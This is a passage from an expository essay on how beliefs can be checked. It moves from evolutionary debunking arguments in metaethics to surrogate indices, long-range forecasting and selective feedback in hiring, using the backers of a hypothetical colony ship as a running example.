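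Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that a claim need not explain the evidence for it. If Smith stays in the sun all day, that is evidence that he will have sunburn tomorrow, although the sunburn does not explain why he stayed out. Likewise, the children's cruelty could be evidence that their act is wrong even if the wrongness explains nothing. But people know that sun causes sunburn because they have seen both many times. Nobody can establish in the same way that cruelty makes acts wrong, so the children's cruelty is evidence of wrongness only to someone who already accepts that principle.

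### Street's dilemma

The origin of a belief can also count against it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts an example from Richard Joyce, in which you discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief may still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there. But you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have made you believe it whether or not it was true.

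*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think that they have reason to survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite attitudes would have left fewer descendants, because they would have endangered themselves and attacked their young. Street adds that natural selection probably shaped these judgements indirectly, through simpler tendencies that people share with other animals, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help those who have groomed it.

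This creates a dilemma for moral realists, who hold that some things are good or bad independently of anybody's attitudes. If they say natural selection had nothing to do with these truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led people to them. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. If realists say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths, they are making a scientific claim, and there is a simpler one. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not it is true that parents should care for their children. Some realists defend the claim about detection. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) argues that the three main objections to it fail.

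The argument may undermine more than morality. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard University handout, describes the common reply that if the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. It would then apply to the backers' preference for simple laws of physics, which supports their confidence that the ship goes on existing, as well as to their concern for the settlers.

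Other debunking arguments have narrower targets, and one might help the backers. Dale and Saad report that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think evolution undermines selfish values but not impartial benevolence. It is easy to see why selection would favour people who put their own families first, but much harder to see why it would favour people who care about strangers in another supercluster. If they are right, the argument threatens the backer who counts strangers at half more than the one who counts them fully. But impartial concern may itself be an evolved feeling for relatives and allies that reflection has extended to everyone.

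### Third factors

Enoch offered an influential realist answer in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010). He suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, natural selection gave people attitudes that favour something good when it gave them attitudes that favour survival. Survival is the third factor that connects these attitudes to the moral truth, though neither caused the other, so the match between them is not a great coincidence.

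One objection is that evolution would have led people to believe that survival is good whether or not it was true. Realists who use this belief to show that evaluative beliefs are reliable therefore seem to assume what they have to prove. They reply that nobody can defend any way of forming beliefs without relying on it at some point. For example, scientists explain why eyesight is reliable by using facts about light and eyes, many of which they learned by looking.

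That comparison overlooks that the study of eyesight could have shown our eyes to be unreliable, and in places it did, since researchers found that each eye has a blind spot. Enoch's explanation, however, seems bound to support the attitudes of any creature that values its own survival. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin supposed that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Such people could argue, as Enoch does, that their survival is good, that evolution gave them attitudes that promote it, and that their attitudes are therefore roughly right.

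In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) tries to avoid assuming anything about value by considering two possibilities. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, evolution led people roughly in the right direction by making them seek pleasure and avoid pain. If not, people are probably badly wrong about value, and a realist can accept that. Either way, evolution gives realists no new reason to worry. This argument may save realism, but the backers can't use it to find out which possibility is true.

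### Reflective equilibrium

Without observation, people usually test their moral beliefs against one another. John Rawls called the goal of this process reflective equilibrium. A person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases, and changes whichever she finds less convincing until they fit. For instance, most people give up the principle that five survivors are always better than one when they see that it would allow a doctor to kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others.

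A backer might start with the principle that everyone's happiness counts equally, then notice that it seems to imply she was wrong to pay for her daughter's music lessons when the money could have gone to the ship. She may decide that the lessons were selfish, or that the principle applies only to money she holds on behalf of others. Either way, she has corrected one of her moral views without any news from the colony.

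The standard objection to testing moral judgements against one another is that making bad judgements consistent does not improve them, and people who start with different judgements may reach different conclusions. Street's argument strengthens this objection, because a person who uses some of her evolved judgements to assess others has no independent check on any of them. Defenders can answer that every inquiry starts from existing beliefs, and that anyone who discarded everything evolution gave her would have nothing left to think with. That is a good reason to use the method, but it does not prove that the method leads to the truth.

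The objection is much weaker against a constructivist like Street, who denies that there is an independent moral truth that the method could miss. She describes a view on which a person has a reason to do something if they would judge so in reflective equilibrium. They can still be wrong about their reasons now, because they may not have thought things through. A drawback of this view is that two backers who would reach different equilibria may both be right, even if one wants to launch and the other wants to stop her.

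### Agreement among inquirers

Agreement between people who started with very different moral views might provide some of the independence that one person's reflection lacks. If two surveyors using different instruments get the same height for a mountain, that is evidence that they are right. Perhaps the same is true when societies with different religions and histories come to agree that slavery is wrong.

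But agreement is good evidence only if its causes are independent. If the surveyors' instruments came from the same faulty batch, their agreement is very weak evidence. Widely shared moral beliefs may have a common cause in evolution, and Street cites some of these beliefs as evidence that they do. Trade, conquest and imitation can also spread a belief whether or not it is true. Agreement is stronger evidence when it goes against people's interests or their evolved preferences, as when slaveholders came to condemn slavery.

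Disagreement is not conclusive either. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, examines the arguments that moral disagreement refutes realism. He finds that some clearly fail and others raise a challenge, but he sees no reason to think realists can't meet it. Realists can say, for example, that some people are mistaken, perhaps because they have something to gain. Still, if thoughtful people with nothing at stake think that 100 is far too high, the backers have a reason to reconsider the figure.

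### The comparison with mathematics

Harman rejected the argument that ethics might do without observation because mathematics does. People know that 5 + 7 = 12 even though nobody observes the number twelve, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support it indirectly. Purely moral assumptions never seem to help explain observations in this way.

Enoch answers that moral truths are indispensable for deliberation. As the philosopher Alex Worsnip explains, Enoch argues that people can't deliberate about what to do without relying on truths about what they have reason to do, and that this justifies believing in such truths, just as being indispensable for explanation justifies believing in other things. He challenges his opponents to say why one kind of indispensability should justify belief and the other shouldn't. One possible answer is that an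 electron has to exist to explain anything, whereas a person can deliberate as long as she believes that some choices are better than others, even if she is wrong.

Mathematicians can also study rival axioms without deciding which are true, but agents have to choose when they act. In one geometry, exactly one parallel to a given line passes through a point not on it, and in another there are many. Mathematicians can study both. The backers can study two moral systems too, but if one requires them to launch and the other forbids it, they can't follow both.

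### Whether moral knowledge would be enough

Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) defends a moral realism on which moral truths are no more mysterious than many other truths, and people know plenty of them. Street had imagined communities that use "good" for different things and argued that no standard independent of their attitudes could show whose use was better. Williamson replies that the communities may still be stating truths that don't depend on what anybody thinks.

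Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, agrees but doubts that this kind of realism gives people what they wanted from it. Suppose the backers somehow learn that they ought to launch. Another community has a similar word, "ought-twin", for a different standard, and the backers learn that they ought-twin to keep the money. Both claims are true, so the backers still have to decide which to act on. Saying that they ought to do what they ought to do doesn't help, because they also ought-twin to do what they ought-twin to do.

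Saying that nobody has any reason to care about the twin doesn't solve the problem, because "reason" has a twin as well. Someone might also reply that a person who sincerely concludes that she ought to launch has no further question to ask. Clarke-Doane answers that whatever settles the question for her is either another fact, with its own twin, or a commitment, which is not a fact. He thinks the only views that avoid the problem are those descended from Ayer's, which treat a moral conclusion as a kind of decision or intention.

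He suggests that moral knowledge may not be necessary either. To decide to help a drowning child, a person needs to know that the child is drowning and that she can reach him, but not that helping would be good. That seems right about the child, but nothing in the example competes with saving him. The backers know that the settlers could be happy and that people at home need help. These facts support different choices, so the backers still need some way to weigh them.

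### Correcting the figure

The backers don't have to show that 100 is exactly right. Launching beats spending the money at home if a thriving colony is worth more than about 63, because

0.6 × 63.3 + 0.4 × (−20) ≈ 30.

They do need some way of noticing if their figure should be lower than that, and the views differ on what that could be.

For a realist like Sturgeon, it is reasonable to ask for evidence from observation, and the backers can look for it in what happens to people who live by different values. A realist like Enoch relies mostly on argument, and has to admit that the backers could reason perfectly and still be wrong. For a constructivist, each backer can check the figure against everything else she values, which can show her that the figure is wrong but not that all her values are wrong together.

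For Ayer, asking the backers to verify the 100 is like asking them to verify a command. They can still correct the beliefs about the colony on which their feelings depend, and notice that they treat similar cases differently. Ayer's successors can add that people have attitudes towards their own attitudes. For example, a backer who forgets distant people whenever they are out of the news may disapprove of that tendency and try to change it.

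In *Justice for Hedgehogs*, Dworkin also thinks the demand for outside verification is misplaced, although he believes that moral claims can be true. He holds that theories about what exists have no bearing on how people should treat each other, and that even someone who thinks it makes no difference how we live needs moral reasons for saying so. Thomas Nagel objected to Harman on similar grounds, arguing that a claim about what people have reason to do is not a claim about what best explains anything. A fanatic could use the same defence, and Dworkin would have to answer with better moral arguments, which might not persuade the fanatic.

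Even so, facts about where a conviction came from can weaken it. Suppose that before the ship leaves, a backer asks herself about the dull suburb and finds that she would value the same happiness there at only 60. Unless she can point to something about the colony that justifies the other 40, she should use the lower figure, which makes the launch worth 28.

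## How far do tested beliefs support untested ones?

A backer who lowers the value of a thriving colony to 60 can no longer afford to be far wrong about its chances. At that value, launching beats keeping the money at home only if the colony is more than 62.5% likely to thrive, since

0.625 × 60 + 0.375 × (−20) = 30.

The backers estimate 60%, so it matters a lot how far their tests of engines and sealed habitats near home can support that figure.

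### When a good record carries over

Suppose a panel of advisers tells the backers that the colony will thrive. The advisers have been right on 80% of the yes-or-no questions that anyone could check. If the colony is the same kind of question, the backers can be 80% confident. If it is so different that the advisers are only guessing, their opinion is no better than a coin toss. A backer who finds these two possibilities equally likely should put the chance at

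0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

That is barely enough to launch, and it would be too little if she thought the record had less than about a 42% chance of carrying over to questions that people can't check. She can't estimate that chance from the record, because it contains only questions that people could check.

A record is evidence about an unchecked case if the same mechanism produces the result in both, and if the checked cases are similar in the respects that affect how it works. An engine that runs for ten years near home will obey the same physics on the way to another supercluster. But a ship close to the speed of light hits the thin gas between galaxies so fast that the gas acts like radiation, and a slow test flight won't show what that does to the hull. The backers have a well-tested theory of what fast particles do to metal, so they know that the ship's speed matters here and the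 colour of its paint doesn't.

The backers have nothing as good for communities. Volunteers in a test habitat know they will be released if the food runs out, whereas the settlers' grandchildren will never have volunteered and will be unable to leave. These differences may matter little, but the backers have no theory for estimating how much they matter. A successful habitat test therefore supports their estimate less than an equally successful engine test does.

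### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth wanted to know why experience improves judgement in some fields and not in others. According to *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), he called a field kind if it provides accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked if the feedback is absent or biased. *Kind and Wicked* (2024) adds that feedback is immediate in a kind field but may come late in a wicked one.

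Hogarth's example of a kind environment is weather forecasting. A meteorologist knows a lot about how weather systems develop and soon finds out whether it rained. Hogarth illustrated misleading feedback with the story of a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for recognising typhoid before his patients had clear symptoms. The doctor felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients. He was giving them the disease he predicted, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

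Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, quotes a later paper by Hogarth and two colleagues that distinguishes the setting where people learn something from the setting where they apply it. An environment is kind if the two match. This version describes the backers' situation better, because they may get prompt and accurate feedback about life in their habitat and still learn the wrong lessons about a colony.

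### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

When feedback is delayed but not absent, researchers can sometimes use a surrogate, an outcome measured early to predict a later one. Cancer researchers, for instance, use tumour size to predict survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into a single prediction.

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, explain the method with an experiment that gives cash to the parents of some eight-year-olds. The researchers want to know whether the money helps children finish high school, but they have followed the children only to the age of ten. They proceed in three steps:

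1. They take a different group of children, whose histories they know up to the age of 18, and work out how school enrolment, test scores and height at ten predict graduation.
2. They use this relationship to predict each experimental child's chance of graduating.
3. They compare the average prediction for families that received cash with the average for families that did not. The difference is the estimated effect of the cash.

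In symbols, let *Y* be the late outcome, *S* the early measures, and *X* the facts known before the experiment, such as the parents' education. The surrogate index is

μ(s, x) = E[*Y* | *S* = s, *X* = x],

the average late outcome among people in the older data with early measures s and background x. In a simple randomised experiment, the estimated effect is

(average of μ(*S*, *X*) with treatment) − (average of μ(*S*, *X*) without it).

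If the relationship is linear, this is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose each extra point in mathematics is associated with a 0.8 percentage point increase in the chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 0.5 percentage point increase. If the cash raises mathematics scores by 3 points and reading scores by 4, the estimated effect on graduation is 0.8 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.4 percentage points.

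The method needs the treatment to be random, or as good as random, and two stronger assumptions. Surrogacy means that once we know a child's early measures and background, learning whether the family got cash tells us nothing more about graduation. This requires the cash to affect graduation only through the early measures, so it fails if the cash also raises graduation by improving social skills that nobody measured. Comparability means that the same early results lead to the same late outcomes in the older data and in the experiment. Extending a record requires the same mechanism to operate in both groups and the early measures to capture every difference that matters. The two assumptions are a more exact version of these conditions.

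Athey and colleagues prove that no pattern in the available data can show these assumptions to be false as long as the experiment's late outcomes are missing.

Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on a case whose late outcome they already knew. In the late 1980s, a Californian job-training programme called GAIN randomly assigned welfare recipients in Riverside to a group of 4,405 who could take part and a group of 1,040 who could not. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the late results from Riverside and built an index from data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. They compared the index's estimate with a naive one, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

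| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index (points) | Naive estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |

After a year and a half, the index was very close to the true effect, while the naive estimate was almost twice as large. Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find, and much of the early gain faded. The index accounted for this fading because it used what had happened to people with similar early histories in the other places.

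The test was easier than it looks, though the result is still impressive. The late outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, so the first six quarters made up a sixth of it. Comparability also failed, because later employment was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early results. A gap like this does not bias the estimated effect if it is the same for everyone, because it cancels out when researchers compare the treatment and control groups. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data would have been compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 percentage points to a rise of 12.4.

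Bernard and colleagues tested the index more broadly on nine experiments in poorer countries, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. On average, the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, probably partly because the early measures missed some of the programmes' benefits. They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound, although an index that underestimates on average can still overestimate a particular effect.

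Two other findings are reasons for caution about relying on a good record. An index that predicted late outcomes more accurately in the older data was not noticeably less biased in the experiment. The index estimates also had standard errors about half as large as those from the real late outcomes, so a biased estimate could look more trustworthy than a direct measurement.

### How a surrogate can point the wrong way

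Suppose the backers study old island settlements and find that each extra point of morale in the first year, on a ten-point scale, goes with a 4-point better chance of lasting fifty years. They then test a plan to double the food ration, and it raises morale by 2 points. The index predicts that the plan will improve the settlement's chances by 8 percentage points. But the extra food is next year's seed. Eating it lowers the chances by 20 points in a way that has nothing to do with morale, so the true effect is

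2 × 4 − 20 = −12.

The backers could avoid this mistake by counting the seed as well as measuring morale. Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates for this reason, but using several only helps if someone thinks to count the seed.

A surrogate can mislead even when the treatment works entirely through it. Perhaps fertile soil made the islanders cheerful and also kept them alive, while morale itself did nothing or made them careless. Raising morale would then do no good, or do harm, even if morale had predicted survival well in the past. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how hidden factors like this could lead a website to increase its users' activity now and lose more of them later. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for hidden factors, and *A Sensitivity Analysis of the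 Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) works out which long-term effects remain possible when surrogacy fails.

Short-term effects sometimes reverse over time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. In one experiment, Facebook switched off some of its rules against clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube moved "trashy" videos down its rankings, viewing time was 0.5% lower than in the comparison group after three weeks but higher after three months.

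Most of the experts thought reversals are rare. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months of data. But two months is not very long, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Platforms also tend to stop experiments that are going badly, so they have fewer long records of failures.

The experts generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for experiments of the same kind. A surrogate that predicts the effects of notifications may be very misleading about changes to a ranking algorithm. A surrogate can also stop working once people try to improve it directly. If activity on the seventh day predicts activity on the sixtieth, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days and raise seventh-day activity without making anyone more likely to stay. The backers would have the same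 problem if they chose a crew by its score in the test habitat, because candidates would practise for the test.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. The colony's backers can run one for thirty years and check whether the first year's results predicted the thirtieth's, but they can't check predictions about the colony's later centuries this way.

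### Forecasts over twenty-five years

People also make long-range predictions by judgement, without a formula. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), found that most arguments about whether this works are anecdotal, with optimists listing forecasts that came true and pessimists listing ones that failed. A proper study of new ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years, and old forecasts are often too vague to score. Some are clear enough, such as a 1980 forecast quoted in the report that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual population was about 6.1 billion.

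*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the few studies that waited long enough to check long-range forecasts. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997, 34 people did the same. The second group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Tetlock and colleagues counted 4 of the first group and 11 of the second as experts on nuclear proliferation, and 9 of the second as experts on borders. They chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting them.

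They scored each forecast by the square of its error, the penalty de Finetti favoured. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. They also scored a rule that always forecasts the frequency with which such changes turned out to happen. The rule has an unfair advantage, since nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

| Subject and period | Experts | Other forecasters | Frequency rule |
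|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The nuclear experts forecast better than the others. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. The border experts did no better than anyone else, and errors about borders grew 2.5 times as fast with time. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because building a bomb relies on well-defined engineering principles, while political science has no comparable principles for borders. That fits the idea that success on tested beliefs supports untested ones where people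 understand the mechanism, although Tetlock and colleagues offered the explanation after seeing the results.

The experts' advantage depends on very few events, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that they asked easy questions about a calm period. The evidence for short-range forecasting is much stronger, because researchers can score many questions within months. It suggests that training improves accuracy by 8 to 12% and that selecting the best forecasters improves it by 25 to 40%.

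Good scores can also hide a serious mistake. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. None was used, so the experts scored better, but a single use would have given the others the better score. Nobody can tell from one outcome whether the risk was tiny or the world was lucky. For the next hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same chance, 40% and 42%, so the experts' better record doesn't help anyone choose between those forecasts.

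The backers face a similar difficulty, because small risks add up. Tetlock and colleagues give the standard formula for an event with a chance *f* of happening each year. Its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Suppose the backers want the colony to last 500 years. Its chance of lasting is about 61% if the yearly risk of collapse is 0.1%, but less than 1% if the yearly risk is 1%. A test habitat would have a 97% chance of surviving thirty years at the lower risk and a 74% chance at the higher one, so one success would favour the lower risk by a factor of only 1.3.

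If ten independent habitats all survived, that would favour it by a factor of about 15, which would be well worth paying for. But this calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same for 500 years, and a thirty-year test can't rule out a danger that begins in the second century.

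## How does selective feedback make beliefs look more accurate than they are?

The backers also need to know how a record of tested beliefs came about. Someone who decides which people to hire or which ships to launch gets selective feedback, because those decisions also determine, usually without her meaning them to, which of her own judgements ever get checked.

### The applicants nobody hired

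Hogarth and his fellow psychologist Hillel Einhorn built a model of this problem in 1978 and summarised it in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981). Suppose an employer forms an opinion of each applicant and hires those she thinks good enough. She later sees how they do, but never sees how the people she rejected would have done. In the model, her feedback depends on how good her judgement is, but also on the share of applicants who would succeed (the base rate), the share she hires (the selection ratio), and whether getting the job itself helps people succeed. Einhorn and Hogarth found a wide range of conditions in which a person can become overconfident in poor judgement and stay that way.

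The extreme case is an employer with no skill at all. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 applicants would succeed in the job, and that she hires 200 at random while believing that she is choosing carefully. On average, she gets these results:

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Rejected | 480 | 320 | 800 |

She sees 120 successes and 80 failures. If she assumes that she was right to reject everyone she rejected, her accuracy seems to be

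(120 + 800) / 1,000 = 92%.

In fact she was right about only 320 of the people she rejected, so her true accuracy is

(120 + 320) / 1,000 = 44%.

Few employers do this calculation. An employer who relies on memory will recall some of the 80 people who disappointed her but none of the 480 good workers she turned away, because she never found out they were good.

If she hires a share *s* of the applicants and a share *h* of those succeed, her apparent accuracy is (1 − *s*) + *s* × *h*. The first term is the share she rejects, so an employer who rejects 80% of applicants will appear at least 80% accurate. Even if all 200 of her hires failed, she would seem to be right 80% of the time, although she would really be right only 20% of the time.

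A more careful employer might ignore the people she rejected and note that 60% of those she hired succeeded. That figure is correct, but she can't tell from it whether her judgement helped, because a lottery would have done equally well. A second employer might work in a harder field, where only 200 of 1,000 applicants would succeed. If she hires 200 and 110 of them do well, her success rate is 55%, nearly three times what a lottery would give her, yet her record looks slightly worse than that of the employer who chose at random.

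People also seem to find it easier to count successes than to work out success rates. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments with simulated opinion polls in which William Estes found that people remembered how often something had happened rather than how probable it was. To turn a count into a probability, a person must also keep track of the times it didn't happen, which takes more attention and memory. An employer who has hired for thirty years can recall many successes even if she never did better than choosing applicants at random.

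### When the choice improves the outcome

Suppose the company now trains everyone it hires, and that training rescues half of the people who would otherwise fail. Of the 200 people hired at random, 160 now succeed, and the employer's apparent accuracy rises to

(160 + 800) / 1,000 = 96%.

The training would have helped the rejected applicants too. With training, 800 of the 1,000 would succeed, so she has turned away 640 good workers and was right to reject only 160. Her true accuracy in judging who would succeed if hired is

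(160 + 160) / 1,000 = 32%.

The training has made her look better and her judgement worse, though she chooses exactly as she did before.

The New York doctor gave his patients typhoid while examining their tongues, so his own action produced the whole outcome. Einhorn called such tasks "outcome-irrelevant learning structures". Good results in these tasks don't correct poor judgement, and may even reinforce it, if the person doesn't understand what produces the results. An employer who knew that training rescues half of the hires who would otherwise fail could allow for it, but one who has never thought about it will probably credit her own judgement.

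### Fifty students a medical school did not want

Occasionally, a chance event reveals how rejected applicants would have done. In 1979 a new law required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students. The school had already rejected these applicants, mostly because of how they came across in unstructured interviews, where interviewers could ask each applicant different questions. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2012) describes a follow-up study that compared them with the students the school had initially accepted, at the end of medical school and after one further year of training. The study found no meaningful differences between the two groups in dropout rates, academic and clinical performance, or honours earned.

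Fifty students are too few to rule out a modest difference. Good teaching may also have brought weaker students up to the level of the others, as training does in the employer example. But the school would still have been wrong to think that the applicants it rejected would have made worse doctors. Without the legislature, it would have kept seeing its chosen students do well and had no reason to doubt its interviews.

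Other evidence is more favorable to interviews. *Comparison of communication skills between medical students admitted after interviews* covers 187 students admitted either after interviews or on academic merit. Overall, the two groups had similar communication scores in a practical examination. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of doing badly were about a third as high for students admitted after interviews as for the others. That estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about an eighth to about five sixths. Interviews may help a school avoid a few very poor communicators even if they don't help it rank the other applicants.

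### Confidence from a meaningless interview

The employer in the example starts out trusting her own judgement. Dana and colleagues tested how easily people come to trust interviews, using a prediction anyone could check. They asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to interview another student for 20 minutes and predict that student's average grade for a particular term. Before predicting, the interviewers learned the student's previous average, and the experimenters told them it was the best single predictor of later grades.

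Some interviewers could ask whatever they liked. Others could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. For half of this second group, the student being interviewed switched to answers unrelated to the truth after a break in the middle, without the interviewer knowing. The student looked at the first letters of the last two words in each question and answered yes if both came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. A student asked "Do you study every night?" would therefore say no, because *e* is in the first half and *n* is in the second.

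Some of the students giving the answers worried that the interviews would break down, but none did. Interviewers rated how much they agreed that the interview had given them valuable information, on a scale from 1 to 4. Those who got nonsense answers averaged 3.31, compared with 3.00 for those who got truthful answers to the same kind of question and 3.12 for those who could ask anything. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the interviewers noticed anything wrong.

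The interviews also made the predictions worse. The interviewers' predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual grades, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. When the same people predicted the grades of a student they had not met, using only background information, the correlation was 0.61. The previous average alone did slightly better, at 0.65. Dana and colleagues think irrelevant details from the conversation diluted the useful information.

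In a second experiment, 64 students watched recordings of interviews that others had conducted, and in half of the recordings every answer was nonsense. The viewers were told afterwards that this was possible, but they still judged 19 of the 32 nonsense interviews to be truthful. This time the interviews did not measurably worsen predictions, which were equally poor without them. The first experiment had only seven sets of grades to predict and the second had eight, so results like these can depend heavily on which students happened to take part. The evidence that people can't tell a useless interview from a useful one is therefore stronger than the evidence that interviews make predictions worse.

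In a third experiment, 169 students ranked the methods by how accurate they expected the predictions to be. More than half ranked a nonsense interview above no interview.

The interviewers' confidence didn't come from good results, because they rated the interview right after making their predictions, before anything had shown them to be right. An illusion like this can persist under selective feedback even if the feedback didn't create it, since an employer who sees most of her recruits succeed will see little evidence against it.

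Professional experience doesn't seem to correct the illusion. *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection* (Highhouse, 2008) describes a survey in which 201 personnel executives rated the unstructured interview above every kind of written test they were asked about, although such tests commonly predict performance better. In another survey, of 206 personnel professionals, more than three times as many agreed as disagreed that tests are an effective way to assess candidates, yet by a similar margin they thought they could learn more from an informal chat. Highhouse attributes this to a belief that experience makes people good at judging others, and reviews research suggesting that it doesn't, in groups including clinicians, judges and parole boards. Selective feedback is one plausible reason the belief survives, though organisations also keep interviews for other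 reasons, such as habit and office politics.

### Filling in what never arrived

The example assumes that the employer counts her rejections as correct. There is some evidence that people do something like this. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) gave people a simple decision task with selective feedback. Participants partly reconstructed their experience from what they knew about the task in general, rather than just remembering the outcomes they had seen.

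In *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?*, Henriksson, Elwin and Juslin tested this idea in three further experiments. In some, the person's decision determined whether they saw the outcome, just as an employer sees only how the people they hire perform. In others, whether the outcome appeared depended on the outcome itself. The results supported the view that when people don't see an outcome, they store the one they think most likely.

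This can turn a reasonable doubt into a spotless record. Suppose the employer is 70% sure, each time she rejects someone, that the person would have failed. If she takes that figure seriously, she should expect to have been wrong about

0.3 × 800 = 240

of the people she rejected. But failure is the most likely outcome in every single case. If she stores the most likely outcome each time, she will remember 800 failures and no mistakes.

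Elwin and colleagues found that selective feedback did not make people perform worse, contrary to what many researchers had feared. Filling in the missing outcomes with one's own expectations can even be useful. An employer with good judgement who remembered only her recruits would think that nearly everybody succeeds, and she might start hiring people she ought to reject. If she assumes that most of the rejected applicants would have failed, she keeps a more realistic picture of the whole group. The same habit does not help an employer who chooses at random, because the outcomes she fills in come from the beliefs that need correcting. So although people performed well in an experiment with a learnable task, in other settings a person's record could still look much better than it is.

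*Living and Learning* (Elwin, 2013) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Using a recruitment task, it suggests that people's beliefs follow the sample they happen to see, and that people can't adjust for how it was selected, even when their own decisions selected it. It isn't clear how this fits with the idea that people fill in missing outcomes, which looks like a kind of adjustment. Perhaps people do adjust, but only with what they already believe, which would give them a fuller picture of the applicants but no independent check on it.

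### Why low estimates last

An employer who rejects good applicants still hires other people. Jerker Denrell, who studies how people and organisations learn, has analysed what happens when a learner can avoid an option altogether. A learner who overrates the option tries it again and discovers her mistake, but one who underrates it stays away and so learns nothing that would change her mind.

Suppose a backer tries a new supplier whose engines pass inspection half the time. She judges the supplier by the share of its engines that have passed so far, and she orders a second engine only if the first one passes. There are three possible results:

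| First engine | Second engine | Probability | Her final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Not ordered | 0.5 | 0% |
| Passes | Fails | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes | Passes | 0.25 | 100% |

Her average estimate is

0.5 × 0% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 100% = 37.5%,

although the true figure is 50%. Each engine was a fair sample of the supplier's work. The bias arises because a bad start ends the test and a good start doesn't.

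This backer is a crude learner, because one bad engine doesn't justify putting a supplier's chances at zero. But a rational learner can get stuck too. Suppose half of all new suppliers are good, with 70% of their engines passing, and the other half are bad, with 30% passing. The backer knows this, and she also knows that 45% of her present supplier's engines pass. Each time, she orders from whichever supplier's engine is more likely to pass.

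An engine from a new supplier has a chance of

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50%,

so she tries one. If it fails, she correctly lowers the probability that the supplier is good from 50% to 30%. The next engine's chance of passing is now

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%,

which is worse than 45%, and she goes back to her old supplier for good. If the first engine passes, she carries on ordering until failures outnumber passes.

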